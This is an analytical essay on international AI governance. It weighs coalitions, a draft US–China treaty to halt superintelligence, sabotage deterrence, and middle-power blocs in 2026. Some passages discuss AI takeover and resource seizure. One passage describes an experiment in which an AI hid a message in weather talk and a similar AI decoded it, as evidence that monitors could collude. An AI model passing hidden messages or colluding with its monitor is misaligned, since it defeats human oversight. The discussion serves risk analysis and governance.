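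These reasons are fragile if an AI system's values are linear, as the gamble in the table shows. A system that received 1% of a vastly larger economy would do better by trying to seize everything if its chance of success were above 1%. The risk of losing what it already had would raise that threshold only slightly, because its present holdings would be tiny compared with the prize. Empty space offers less reassurance than it seems to, because the best resources may go to whoever arrives first. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists races to grab resources beyond Earth among the challenges advanced AI could bring.

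So the plan relies mostly on alignment. Its supporters believe that present methods can produce powerful systems that are essentially aligned, if today's kind of AI remains dominant. Forethought is more cautious. It considers today's systems aligned well enough for many practical purposes, but thinks the problem of making a delegate serve a person's real interests, when flattery would please them more, has not been solved. A small flaw of this kind would matter more when a delegate negotiates a treaty than when it sells a bicycle.

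Drexler would avoid the question of membership. He sees AI as a resource whose work people can divide into bounded tasks, with some systems proposing plans and others criticising and monitoring them. Systems organised this way would have no long-term goals of their own, so people would have nothing to bargain with them about. He expects the systems' opposing roles to make collusion difficult.

Foresight Institute recounts an experiment suggesting that collusion might be easier than he thinks. Researchers gave an AI system secret bad news about Microsoft and told it not to reveal the news, though it could talk about the weather. When someone asked for investment advice, it mentioned clouds on the horizon. Human observers found this cryptic, but another AI system worked out the hidden message. This suggests that a monitor similar to the system it watches could receive messages that people would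 miss, although the demonstration was staged and doesn't show that systems would collude unprompted.

### Gradual progress, several leaders and the advantage of defence

The plan also assumes that AI improves gradually for at least several more years. The steady rise of Epoch AI's index since late 2024 is consistent with that, but *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI could drive a century of technological progress in just a few years. Sensors and secure chips take time to install, so at that pace the coalition's defences might always be a generation behind.

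Gradual progress weakens Drexler's argument, however. His 2024 essay says in a footnote that leaders must face what is in effect a single decision about a very large expansion, because a series of small decisions has different incentives. Thousandfold growth is about ten doublings. For an actor with half of all resources and logarithmic values, if k doublings are still to come and a failed attempt would forfeit all of them, the threshold is

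k/(k + 1)

The threshold chance of success that would justify an attempt is 91% with ten doublings ahead, 75% with three and 50% with one. When growth ends, any chance of success is enough, because in this example leaders no longer lose anything if an attempt fails. For leaders who looked only one doubling ahead, the threshold would be 50% all along. Shared growth therefore holds a coalition together best at the beginning, and the members would have to use that time to build defences that could replace it.

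The assumption that there will be several leaders could also fail. The companies that overtake each other at the frontier are all American, so the US government could remove most of the independent leaders at once by merging or directing them. Supporters of human–AI coalitions accept that their plan fails against an actor with a decisive strategic advantage. Such an actor could ignore the coalition's defences and would have little need to trade with it.

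The assumption that the world favours defence is probably the most uncertain, and it may hold for some technologies but not others. In software, AI could help defenders by writing programs with mathematical proofs that they work as specified. In biology, an attacker may need only one successful pathogen, while a defender has to protect everybody. Drexler suggests that advanced AI could monitor gene synthesis everywhere and stop such a pathogen from being made, but he acknowledges that this level of intervention raises dystopian prospects. A coalition that ran such a system would have to stop its members from using it against their citizens or each other.

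Supporters of the plan argue that people should act as if defence can win, because there may not be much anyone can do if attack has the advantage. This is a good reason to invest in defences, but supporters give up too early on the case where attack has the advantage. Governments could still try to stop anyone from building the most dangerous systems, and that option is most useful before such systems exist.

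## A US–China halt, threats of sabotage, and the talks of 2026

To stop everyone from building superintelligence, governments would first have to stop the United States and China, whose companies do most of the frontier work. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) draft a treaty to do this, led by those two countries. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit whose leaders expect superintelligence built with anything like present methods to kill everyone. But they think even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt, for decades if necessary.

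A halt by one country would gain little time. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but restrained no other country, the next one would probably take a couple of years to catch up. The draft is therefore meant to restrain every country, including those that refuse to sign.

### Limits on training, chips and research

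The draft limits the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what the model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | The developer submits its code and data beforehand, uses only approved techniques, and needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
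| Above 10²⁴ | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Further training of a finished model, above 10²³ | Banned |

The upper limit is a third of the computation the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model, and a thousandth of the 10²⁷ operations in MacAskill's draft treaty. By mid-2025 developers had already trained 50 to 100 models above this limit. People could keep using those models but could not train them much further.

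Members would also have 120 days to move every group of AI chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s into facilities open to inspection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running well, they would need about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴, so an illegal run on a small hidden cluster would be very slow.

That protection weakens as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. If it falls by a factor of a each year, a run at the lower limit matches today's run at the upper limit after

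ln 100 / ln a

years. For a = 3 this is 4.2 years, after which the 16 hidden chips could do in a week what now takes them two years. After ten years a single H100 could do it in about five hours.

The draft therefore bans research on more efficient training of general-purpose systems, on training spread across many sites, and on better AI chips. If the ban cut yearly progress from a factor of 3 to 1.3, the limits would last about 18 years instead of four. For a halt of nearly five decades, yearly progress would have to fall to a factor of about 1.1, unless members kept lowering the limits.

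How long the halt could last thus depends mostly on the research ban, which is also the hardest part to check. Scher and colleagues estimate that top AI companies have around 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. American and Chinese officials would interview people who used to do the banned work, track where they are employed, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Members would offer asylum to whistleblowers. These measures might work well against large projects, but a few people developing a different kind of AI on ordinary computers would be very hard to find.

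### Finding the chips and checking their use

Chips are easier to monitor than ideas. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could easily find data centres with 100,000 chips, and probably those with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100, but the draft's limit is 16. To find smaller clusters, each government would have to search its own territory, using sales records and police powers, while foreign inspectors watched. This would work if the government wanted to find them, but a government that was hiding a project would also be running the search for it.

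New chips would be easier to track. TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced ones with ASML's machines, and two or three companies make most of the memory they need. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a declared data centre. China's own supply chain is growing, so this will get harder unless China joins.

The inspectors must then find out what the chips are being used for. With the methods of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so slow cables would let a company serve its customers but not train a new model. Inspectors could also measure power use, watch through tamper-proof cameras, and rerun a sample of declared work to see whether the results match. Chips that report reliably on their own use would let inspectors check remotely, but Scher and colleagues think these are two to five years away. Until then, people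 would have to stay on site, or owners would have to switch the chips off.

These checks assume that running a finished model is harmless. In August 2025 Scher and colleagues thought existing models were probably not good enough at research to advance superintelligence much, and they warned that a halt should come before such models existed. A year later, by Anthropic's own count, AI systems were doing about a quarter of the company's research and development. If other developers are in a similar position, inspectors would have to check what existing models are working on as well as whether anyone is training a new one. Scher and colleagues say this kind of verification could become much more expensive or even impossible. The draft's assumption about existing models is therefore out of date, as they warned it could be, but its methods for tracking chips are still usable.

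Declared data centres are also easier to attack. The Soviet Union had the same worry about disclosing its facilities under the Baruch Plan. Under a US–China halt, both countries would be exposed at the same time. Scher and colleagues count this as an advantage, because a country whose data centres others can disable has less to gain from cheating.

### Two vetoes

An Executive Council would govern the treaty. Its only members at first would be the United States and China, and it would act only when both agreed, but it could add members later. Scher and colleagues argue that such a small council reflects who has power over AI and allows quick decisions. A technical body under a Director-General would run inspections, track chips and propose changes to the limits, and either country could veto its decisions.

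The vetoes create a gap in enforcement. Any member can ask for a surprise inspection of a suspicious site, but the council must approve it by consensus, so the United States and China could each block an inspection of its own territory. Each could also block a finding that it had broken the treaty. Both would still have their inspectors at declared sites and their own intelligence services, which the treaty forbids members to obstruct. Blocking an inspection would also look suspicious. But if one of them cheated at an undeclared site, the other could do little within the treaty except accuse it.

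The vetoes also make the limits hard to tighten. In an emergency the Director-General can lower them at once, but only for thirty days unless both powers agree to keep the change. If training methods go on improving despite the research ban, the limits will have to be lowered repeatedly to hold capabilities where they are, and either government could weaken the halt by refusing to agree to the reductions.

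The pact would have a broad membership, but the other members would have little say. They could propose amendments, which the council could ignore, and attend a review conference every three years. An amendment would take effect for everyone once the council agreed on it. The two powers have about a fifth of the world's people, more than twice as many as MacAskill's nine founders, but they are only two governments. Together they could impose rules on the rest in this area, though neither could impose them on the other.

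Two rivals may still check each other better than nine allies would, if the only aim is to stop a single actor from seizing control. The same political movement is unlikely to take power in both the United States and China, and neither country depends on the other for protection. Other countries would have no such check on a deal between the two.

The treaty has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the halt once researchers have a multi-year record of solving alignment problems and agree on methods that would work for superintelligence. They also want strong controls on misuse and a single development project under global monitoring. The draft articles do not make these conditions binding and leave the decision to the council. The United States and China could therefore end the halt together at any time, and either could prolong it after everyone else thought the conditions had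 been met. The draft also does not specify who would control the project that followed. The halt would give a broader coalition time to form, but the two powers would not have to include it.

A member can also withdraw on twelve months' notice, but must first give up or disable its large chip clusters. That requirement would deter most countries from leaving. Only force, or devices already in place, could compel the United States or China to comply. Scher and colleagues mention some devices that their draft leaves out, such as switches that let each power permanently shut down the other's chips, and chips that stop working unless several countries renew their licences. Without such devices, the commitment problem remains, because either power could leave if it found a way to pull ahead.

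Critics also worry that a system for tracking chips and scientists would help authoritarian governments. Scher and colleagues accept that it could, but argue that the present course is worse because it might leave one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. That comparison is fair if superintelligence is close, but weaker if the halt and its surveillance last for decades.

### Force against countries outside the treaty

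Countries that joined could buy and run AI chips under supervision. By default, members would not sell chips, or the machines that make them, to countries that stayed outside. If an outsider tried to build superintelligence, members would normally start with sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, the draft allows "Protective Actions", which include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres.

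Any member with credible evidence could take such action without asking the council first. The other members would promise not to retaliate, and the council would review the action afterwards. Because the council decides by consensus, it could not condemn an American or Chinese strike without the attacker's consent. Scher and colleagues want the threat written down because they think clarity makes it more effective. They also require any attacker to name its targets publicly and say what would make it stop.

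This solves much of the free-rider problem in Barrett's models, since a country that stays outside has no chance to get ahead. But a small country would face sanctions or bombing under rules it had no vote on, so it might comply while looking for a way out. The treaty has no other remedy between the two leading powers, and there Protective Actions amount to a threat of war.

### Sabotage without a treaty

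Some strategists think such threats could keep the peace without a halt. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang. The paper argues that a great power would threaten to disable a rival's AI project before the rival could turn its lead into permanent dominance. It calls the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The threats would start with cyberattacks and interference with chip supplies, and could rise to missile strikes on data centres. Once the arrangement matured, governments would monitor each other's projects, keep them vulnerable on purpose, and perhaps share control of off-switches. Everyone could then continue developing AI at a similar pace.

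The idea appeals mainly because it needs no negotiation, so it could exist before any coalition does. But a government has to detect a bid for dominance in time to stop it. Satellites can show a data centre but not what is running inside it. An intelligence explosion driven by better software might have few outward signs, and an attack on the buildings would not destroy copies of the model kept elsewhere.

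False alarms are just as serious. Suppose that in any year there is a 2% chance that a rival is making a bid for dominance. Intelligence agencies raise the alarm in 90% of the years when it is, and in 10% of the years when it isn't. Fewer than one alarm in six is real, and the chance of at least one false alarm in ten years is 64%. A government that considered domination twenty times worse than the consequences of sabotage would sabotage its rival if it put the chance of a real bid above 5%, so it would act on every alarm.

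Escalation is harder to control under threats of sabotage than under nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate against a visible attack, so it doesn't have to act unless one occurs. A government threatening sabotage must strike first, on suspicion, at an opponent that may have nuclear weapons. Hidden sabotage is less provocative, but the victim may mistake it for a fault and carry on, or blame the wrong country. Powell's model suggests that sabotage is also tempting because it destroys little. Each government has a strong reason to bury or disperse its data centres, which would make the threat against it less credible.

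The red line is also hard to place. If governments named an exact capability, developers could stop just short of it and prepare to cross quickly. If governments left the line vague, a rival might cross it without knowing. The share of Anthropic's research done by AI grew quickly, but at no point did that growth give an obvious reason for a strike. A limit on training runs is clearer, but it would miss progress that comes from software.

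Even if the threats worked perfectly, they would only stop one state from dominating the others. AI systems could still escape everyone's control if all states advanced together. Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, seems worried about this himself. According to VOA, the American state broadcaster, he wrote on 22 November 2026 that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence 1,000 times smarter than people.

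A multi-sovereign version would add an international organisation that would hold most frontier computing power in a few secure facilities and coordinate development there. The organisation could cut off dangerous projects. Member states could also do so, first through collective off-switches and, in extreme cases, by acting alone. Middle powers such as France and Britain could start the coalition and announce beforehand what would make them intervene.

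This improves detection, because members would watch a few sites they could already access. Whether it reduces false alarms depends on how many states must agree before the switch works. Suppose nine states each have a 50% chance of noticing a real bid for dominance and a 5% chance each year of raising a false alarm.

| States needed to use the switch | Chance of stopping a real bid | Chance of a mistaken shutdown each year |
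|---|---|---|
| One | 99.8% | 37% |
| Three | 91% | 0.8% |
| Five | 50% | 0.003% |

Three looks like a good compromise, but the table is based on the assumption that states judge independently. In practice they share intelligence and would often make the same mistake. The right to intervene alone also restores much of the danger in the table's first row, since any state that failed to persuade the others could still act. The organisation would also be worth capturing, like MacAskill's shared project.

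Starting would be the hardest part, because the United States and China would have to put their most valuable computers under shared control at the urging of countries with much less military power. A threat from France or Britain to disable an American data centre would be difficult to believe and would endanger an alliance they depend on.

### The case for racing and the reply

Many people in Washington draw the opposite conclusion, that if AI can give one country control, it should be theirs. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, state the case for racing carefully before they attack it. It rests on four assumptions:

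- It is technically possible to build AGI soon.
- Whoever controls AGI while rivals do not gains a decisive strategic advantage.
- A nation's security and prosperity depend on who gets that advantage.
- Another country is already racing or probably will.

Supporters add that earlier AGI would bring earlier cures and faster growth. They also say that alignment researchers need advanced models to study, so slowing AI down would slow safety research too. And if an intelligence explosion is coming, even a short lead at the start could be decisive.

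Under these assumptions, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate it with the payoffs in the third column below, where only the order of the numbers matters. The last column subtracts a made-up number of points for the danger that racing creates for both countries, 2 if one races and 3 if both do.

| This country | Its rival | Payoff if racing is safe | Payoff if racing is dangerous |
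|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Holds back | 3 | 3 |
| Races | Holds back | 4 | 2 |
| Holds back | Races | 0 | −2 |
| Races | Races | 2 | −1 |

In the third column, racing is better whatever the rival does, but in the last column it is better only if the rival races too. With the last column's numbers, a country should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do the same. Verification helps in such a game because it raises that probability, while open preparations to race lower it.

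Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that the danger is large even for the likely winner. They describe five ways AI could cause a catastrophe, which they define as at least 100 million deaths or something comparably bad. A misaligned AGI could take over, or someone could use an obedient one to dominate the world. A country that feared losing could start a preventive war. Rapid disruption could cause social systems to fail one after another, or people could gradually hand over all their power to AI systems. The five scenarios rest on different assumptions, so a reader who rejects one scenario still has reason to worry about the others.

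The argument against racing is strong on preventive war and misalignment, since haste clearly makes both more likely. It is weaker on the gradual loss of power, which could also happen even if AI were developed more slowly. Only the risk that racing adds counts against it, and nobody has a good estimate of that risk.

They also doubt that the winner could completely dominate the losers. If they are right, there is less to gain by winning and less to lose by falling behind, which makes it easier to hold back. They accept that racing may make sense if the other side is certain to race, but they find that certainty implausible. They think cooperation, perhaps with careful deterrence, can influence what the other side does.

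The best remaining argument for a lead is that it gives the country in front time to be careful, like the leader in the race model by Armstrong and colleagues. But that leader gives up some of its advantage to be safe, and a government whose goal is to stay ahead might not.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In September 2026, President Trump received the Chinese leader Xi Jinping in Washington. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House announced the two countries would hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's name for AI in general, and open a channel for reporting serious incidents. The announcement did not define an incident or specify what each side would have to report.

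American officials limited the dialogue from the start. In *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, Stan (2026) quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, who wrote that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, gave a fuller account on 10 November. He said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Six days later the United States tightened its restrictions on China's access to AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries.

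Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* also quotes a narrower version from the same interview, that "no major military operation" should start without a human involved. The first version would cover a drone choosing a target, while the second might not. VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement, so outsiders cannot tell which version the leaders meant.

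News' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026) reports that Trump, Xi and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, issued a joint declaration in Shenzhen that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". The AI understanding has no such written declaration behind it, only Bessent's and Trump's word.

Even a clear rule might change little in practice. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments define which decisions people must make. A person who approves every recommendation within seconds is still technically involved in the decision. Neither government could easily check the other's command systems.

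Both governments still refuse to slow AI through regulation, as Nautilus reported. Bessent said that the United States "must stay ahead" and called Chinese models dangerous. Trump's position is less consistent. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, reports that Trump announced "joint guardrails" with China and said that both leaders wanted moderate safety regulations, but none that would destroy trillions of dollars of value. He also said that "whoever wins SI wins". In Shenzhen he had rejected "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA.

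The table compares the draft treaty with what the two governments had announced by late November.

| | Draft halt agreement | US–China talks of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Treaty with no end date | White House announcement and spoken accounts |
| Joint decisions | Council of two with vetoes, and a technical body | A dialogue with no power to decide |
| Training and research | Strict limits and bans | No limits |
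| Chips | Members declare them, and may normally trade them | The United States restricts sales to China |
| Verification | Inspectors on site, tracking from the factory | Exchange of testing methods, no inspections |
| Incidents and disputes | Reply within 36 hours, explanation within five days | Alert channel, with no public definition of an incident |
| Military use | Covers military data centres, but not who takes military decisions | Humans involved in at least major operations |
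| Other countries | Trade bans, sanctions and, finally, force | No common policy |

American chip policy is moving away from the treaty. Under the draft, China could normally buy AI chips once it had joined and accepted monitoring, which the United States would also accept. Washington now tries to keep its lead by denying China those chips, which encourages China to build a supply chain that foreign inspectors would know less about. Each power is also organising its own group of countries, the United States through Pax Silica and China through a new AI organisation.

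The talks have made the most progress on the easiest items. Scher and colleagues list hotlines between American and Chinese officials, and joint work on standards for testing models, among the things governments could do immediately, long before a halt. The two governments have agreed on a communication channel and promised to share testing methods. Neither step requires much of them or reduces anyone's lead, which is probably why they could agree so quickly. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that they would accept a halt.

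The channel could still matter in a crisis. If an AI system attacked a Chinese power grid without orders, Chinese officials might mistake the attack for American sabotage, and a quick explanation could prevent retaliation. But without inspections, they would have little reason to believe the explanation. Trump and Xi are likely to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami. They could make a small addition to what they have already agreed by defining an incident in writing and requiring each side to report one within a fixed number of hours. Each side could then sometimes detect whether the other had broken the agreement.

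## Coalitions of middle powers and the two rival blocs

The talks between Washington and Beijing leave out every other country, including those that supply the machines and materials for making AI chips. Many of these countries are middle powers, which have economic or diplomatic influence but cannot individually match the United States or China in AI. Together they might be able to press the United States and China to accept safety rules, or at least make it harder for them to ignore everyone else.

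Middle powers also depend on the leading AI countries for access to the best models. In 2026 Anthropic extended access to Mythos, its most advanced model, to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. Within two weeks, the US government ordered the company to cut off all foreign access, though it later lifted the order. In their Carnegie Endowment article *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil (2026) treat this as a reminder that most of the world can use the best AI only as long as Washington allows it.

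### What middle powers could withhold or offer

Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026), a call for research proposals, lists what these countries have to bargain with, including their part in the chip supply chain, their markets and talent, and their ability to act as neutral inspectors. The table gives rough judgements of how useful the main assets would be against a leader that refused to cooperate.

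| Asset | When the leader would feel it | Main cost of using it |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking machines | After a year or more | Lost sales, many of them to other middle powers |
| Chipmaking materials | Within months, as stocks run out | Buyers find other suppliers |
| Markets | As soon as a ban starts, but laws can take years | Worse AI for their own companies and public |
| Talent | Over several years | Researchers emigrate |
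| Electricity and data centres | At once, for the machines they host | Lost investment |
| Testing and verification | Only if the leader wants an agreement | Very little |

The Dutch company ASML's machines look like the strongest lever, but an embargo would leave existing factories running. Suppose the world's stock of AI computing power doubles every year. Factories are then adding chips at a yearly rate of 69% of the present stock. If an embargo holds output at a fraction f of today's level, the shortfall after t years is

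1 − (1 + 0.69ft)/2ᵗ

| What suppliers withhold | After 6 months | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| New machines (output stays flat) | 5% | 15% | 40% |
| New machines and repairs (output halves) | 17% | 33% | 58% |
| Finished chips (output stops) | 29% | 50% | 75% |

The growth rate and the effects on output are made up, but other numbers would give a similar pattern. An embargo on machines matters a great deal over two years but hardly at all over a few months. If an intelligence explosion took ten weeks, the embargo would reduce the leader's computing power by less than 1%.

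The embargo would also hurt Taiwan before it hurt American companies. Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips those companies use, so the Netherlands would have to stop selling to Taiwan, and probably to South Korea. Taiwan could withhold its chips from American companies, but it relies on American protection against China.

ASML itself would suffer badly. It earns only 1% of its revenue in Europe and sells its most advanced machines almost entirely to the United States and East Asia, according to IO+'s *ASML, Airbus and Siemens launch European tech coalition* (2026). Its machines also contain American parts, which Washington could withhold. Washington is currently the one pressuring the Netherlands. Congress is working on the MATCH Act, which would further restrict ASML's sales and repairs of somewhat older machines in China. The Dutch and French governments strongly oppose the bill.

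Restricting materials would disrupt chipmaking sooner, because factories use them up every day. Japan tried something like this in 2019, when it tightened controls on exports of three chipmaking materials to South Korea. Korean factories kept running, and Korea invested in making the materials itself and buying them elsewhere. This suggests that a supplier can lose its leverage by using it, though some materials are much harder to replace than others.

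Market access is a more ordinary kind of leverage. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr's argument that countries such as India, Japan, Brazil and the EU's members should admit AI companies only if they accept safety tests and independent audits. Suppose the tests would cost a company 5% of its revenue, and that ten countries each provide 2%. It would take at least three of them to persuade the company. If it then tests its models for everyone, the other seven countries also benefit, without having risked their access to the models. Each country would therefore rather leave the demand to three others, which is Barrett's free-rider problem on a small scale.

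Conditions on market access apply only to models that a company wants to sell. A developer could keep its best system in-house and use it for AI research, which is where an intelligence explosion would start. Such conditions are therefore probably better for making commercial AI safer than for stopping a seizure of power.

Countries with cheap electricity can host data centres and switch them off. If a leader kept 15% of its computing power abroad and lost it all, recovering would take about three months at the growth rate assumed above. The hosts could do this only once, since nobody would build there again. Forethought suggests a friendlier approach, in which countries build secure data centres with AI companies in return for guaranteed access to the best models. It also advises them to buy shares in the companies and to use AI widely, so that cutting them off would cost the companies more.

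Foreign data centres would strengthen AI companies in their dealings with the US government, which Forethought counts as an advantage. It is one if the danger is an overbearing government. But if a company tries to seize control, its own government is the main check on it, and data centres abroad might weaken that check.

Talent is slower to use and likely to lose value as AI takes over more of the research. Governments could offer researchers better jobs, but a democracy would find it hard to forbid its citizens to work in California. Testing depends on the leader's consent. *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the Trump administration lifted a block on American developers giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to their models. Washington had been able to keep the institute out even though it is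 among the most experienced in the world. Neutral inspectors would be much more valuable if the United States and China wanted an agreement but did not trust each other to check it.

### The call for control of frontier AI

On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Norway and Finland published a joint statement on advanced AI. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) gives the full text. The statement has 22 signatories, from 20 countries and the European Commission. The countries include Denmark, Iceland, Estonia and Latvia from the Nordic and Baltic region, as well as Germany, the Netherlands, Spain, Canada, Australia, Singapore, South Africa, Kenya, Türkiye, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates.

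The statement asks for three things:

- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and enough access for independent evaluators.
- Governments should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that all regions have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN members should explore creating an institution that sets standards, enables verification, and convenes states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

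The last item resembles MacAskill's convention, but it doesn't define the threshold or include a pause. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the statement is not binding and creates neither an agency nor a testing regime. The statement doesn't even commit the signatories to require testing in their own countries, which they could do without anyone else's permission.

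Signing required little of the members, which probably explains how fast the group formed. Jonas Gahr Støre, the Norwegian prime minister, said that Canada's Mark Carney agreed by text message within ten minutes, according to Reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report. On the timing condition, countries can agree on a statement like this almost immediately, but the slow work of verification and enforcement has not begun.

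The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan, South Korea and India did not sign. Alexander Stubb, the Finnish president, hopes that Washington and Beijing will join eventually. In an interview with Politico, he said he would prefer a UN body like the International Atomic Energy Agency but had left the form open to avoid putting off governments that distrust the UN. InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026), which reports the interview, adds that the organisers chose not to ask for a slowdown. President Trump nevertheless told the UN the next day that the United States would reject any "globalist" scheme to control AI.

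By late October, LaForge and Orr had counted more than 30 political leaders behind a call for closer coordination and an international AI agency. They probably meant the same statement, which stayed open for signatures. More signatures add legitimacy, but many analysts doubt that a standards body could do much without the two leading countries. The signatories are also mostly users of AI rather than producers.

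The campaign has continued in smaller steps. Norway will make frontier AI safety its priority when it chairs Nordic-Baltic digital cooperation in 2027, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026). Britain stayed out of the statement but agreed with Norway in November to share methods for testing AI and explore cooperation on computing power. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* commits them only to "explore collaboration", but such technical links could make verification quicker to set up later.

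### Pax Silica and the World AI Cooperation Organisation

The countries with the most leverage over chips are already working with the United States. In December 2025, the United States launched Pax Silica, a partnership to secure AI supply chains, with Japan, South Korea, Australia, Singapore and Israel. Evertiq's *EU ansluter sig till Pax Silica för AI och halvledare* (2026) reports that the EU, the Netherlands, Germany and Greece joined in June 2026. At least six of the 20 countries behind the Norwegian and Finnish statement also belong to Pax Silica.

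On 15 November the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration with Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Anews reports that the United States expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign a week later.

The declaration, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints, defines two things that members should protect. One is sensitive technology that could give hostile actors a military advantage or "undue economic leverage" over members. The other is critical infrastructure, such as ports, power supplies and data networks. It proposes five working groups:

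- policies that favour innovation
- the use of AI in important industries
- cooperation on supply chains
- secure hubs for those supply chains
- security and resilience.

None of these subjects covers who should control the most advanced systems. The declaration recognises the importance of "mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies", but it doesn't promise any member access to any model, so an order like the one in June would apparently not breach it. Members also agree to reduce excessive dependence on particular suppliers. That makes sense as protection against China, but if it also helps the United States find alternatives to Dutch machines or Japanese materials, it will weaken the partners' leverage over Washington.

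Pax Silica is therefore a coalition of many states, but so far it does not bind its leader to joint decisions. The State Department said at the launch that it did not mean to isolate any country, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Asked about the declaration, a Chinese spokeswoman said Beijing opposed "closed, exclusive groupings".

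China has its own group, the World AI Cooperation Organisation, which 29 countries founded in Shanghai in mid-2026. Business Standard names Pakistan, Russia and Kazakhstan among the founders and says Indonesia has also joined. The Chinese government presents the group as open to everyone and attracts members with cheap models they can download and run themselves. China has also given grants or loans for projects involving AI in at least 77 low- and middle-income countries. A country that runs a downloaded Chinese model is harder to cut off than one that rents an American model, though it still needs chips and would not automatically get newer versions.

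### Kazakhstan's two memberships

Kazakhstan joined both groups within about three weeks. Its AI minister went to Washington in June to join Pax Silica, and then to Shanghai to sign the founding agreement of the Chinese organisation. In September its president also signed the Norwegian and Finnish statement.

Kazakhstan has about 21 million people, cheap electricity, and minerals that the AI industry needs. It has an investment deal worth up to $10 billion, involving Nvidia, to build a "data centre valley". Local officials say Chinese companies invested a record $2.8 billion in the country in 2025. Dana Masalimova, a former Kazakh diplomat, told Business Standard that "we don't want this binary choice" but called her country's position very precarious.

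Washington seems to want countries to choose between the blocs. The State Department said that countries "can't be trusted partners in Pax Silica" while substantively taking part in initiatives that promote a competing vision. The word "substantively" lets Washington decide how much participation is too much. Expelling Kazakhstan from Pax Silica would convincingly warn other countries, including Singapore, which says it is considering the Chinese organisation, but it might also lead Kazakhstan to send its minerals to China.

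A country benefits from hedging between the two powers as long as both are competing for its support. It benefits less once it has built data centres that run on one power's chips, because that power can then demand loyalty as a condition of supplying replacements. Kazakhstan may therefore have its best bargaining position now, before its data centre valley is finished.

Countries in both groups could help a broader coalition by hosting inspectors or talks that neither power would accept on the other's territory. But if each power rewards countries for leaving the other's group, middle powers will negotiate one at a time, as Qin's neighbours did.

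### Four scenarios and the case for acting together

Which assets matter depends on how AI develops. Winter-Levy and his co-authors sort the possibilities by two variables. One is the speed of progress at the frontier. The other is the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and cheap or open alternatives. They describe Chokepoint World as fast progress with a large gap, and the names of the other three scenarios suggest this arrangement:

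| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| Slower progress | Adopt for Advantage | Tiered Access |
| Fast progress | Transform or Die | Chokepoint World |

If AI progress is slow and cheap models are nearly as good as the best, a country that Washington cuts off loses little, and it gains most by using AI well. If progress is fast and the gap between cheap models and the best is small, the country can still get capable AI but has to adapt its economy very quickly. If progress is slow and the gap is large, it has time to bargain for access to the better models.

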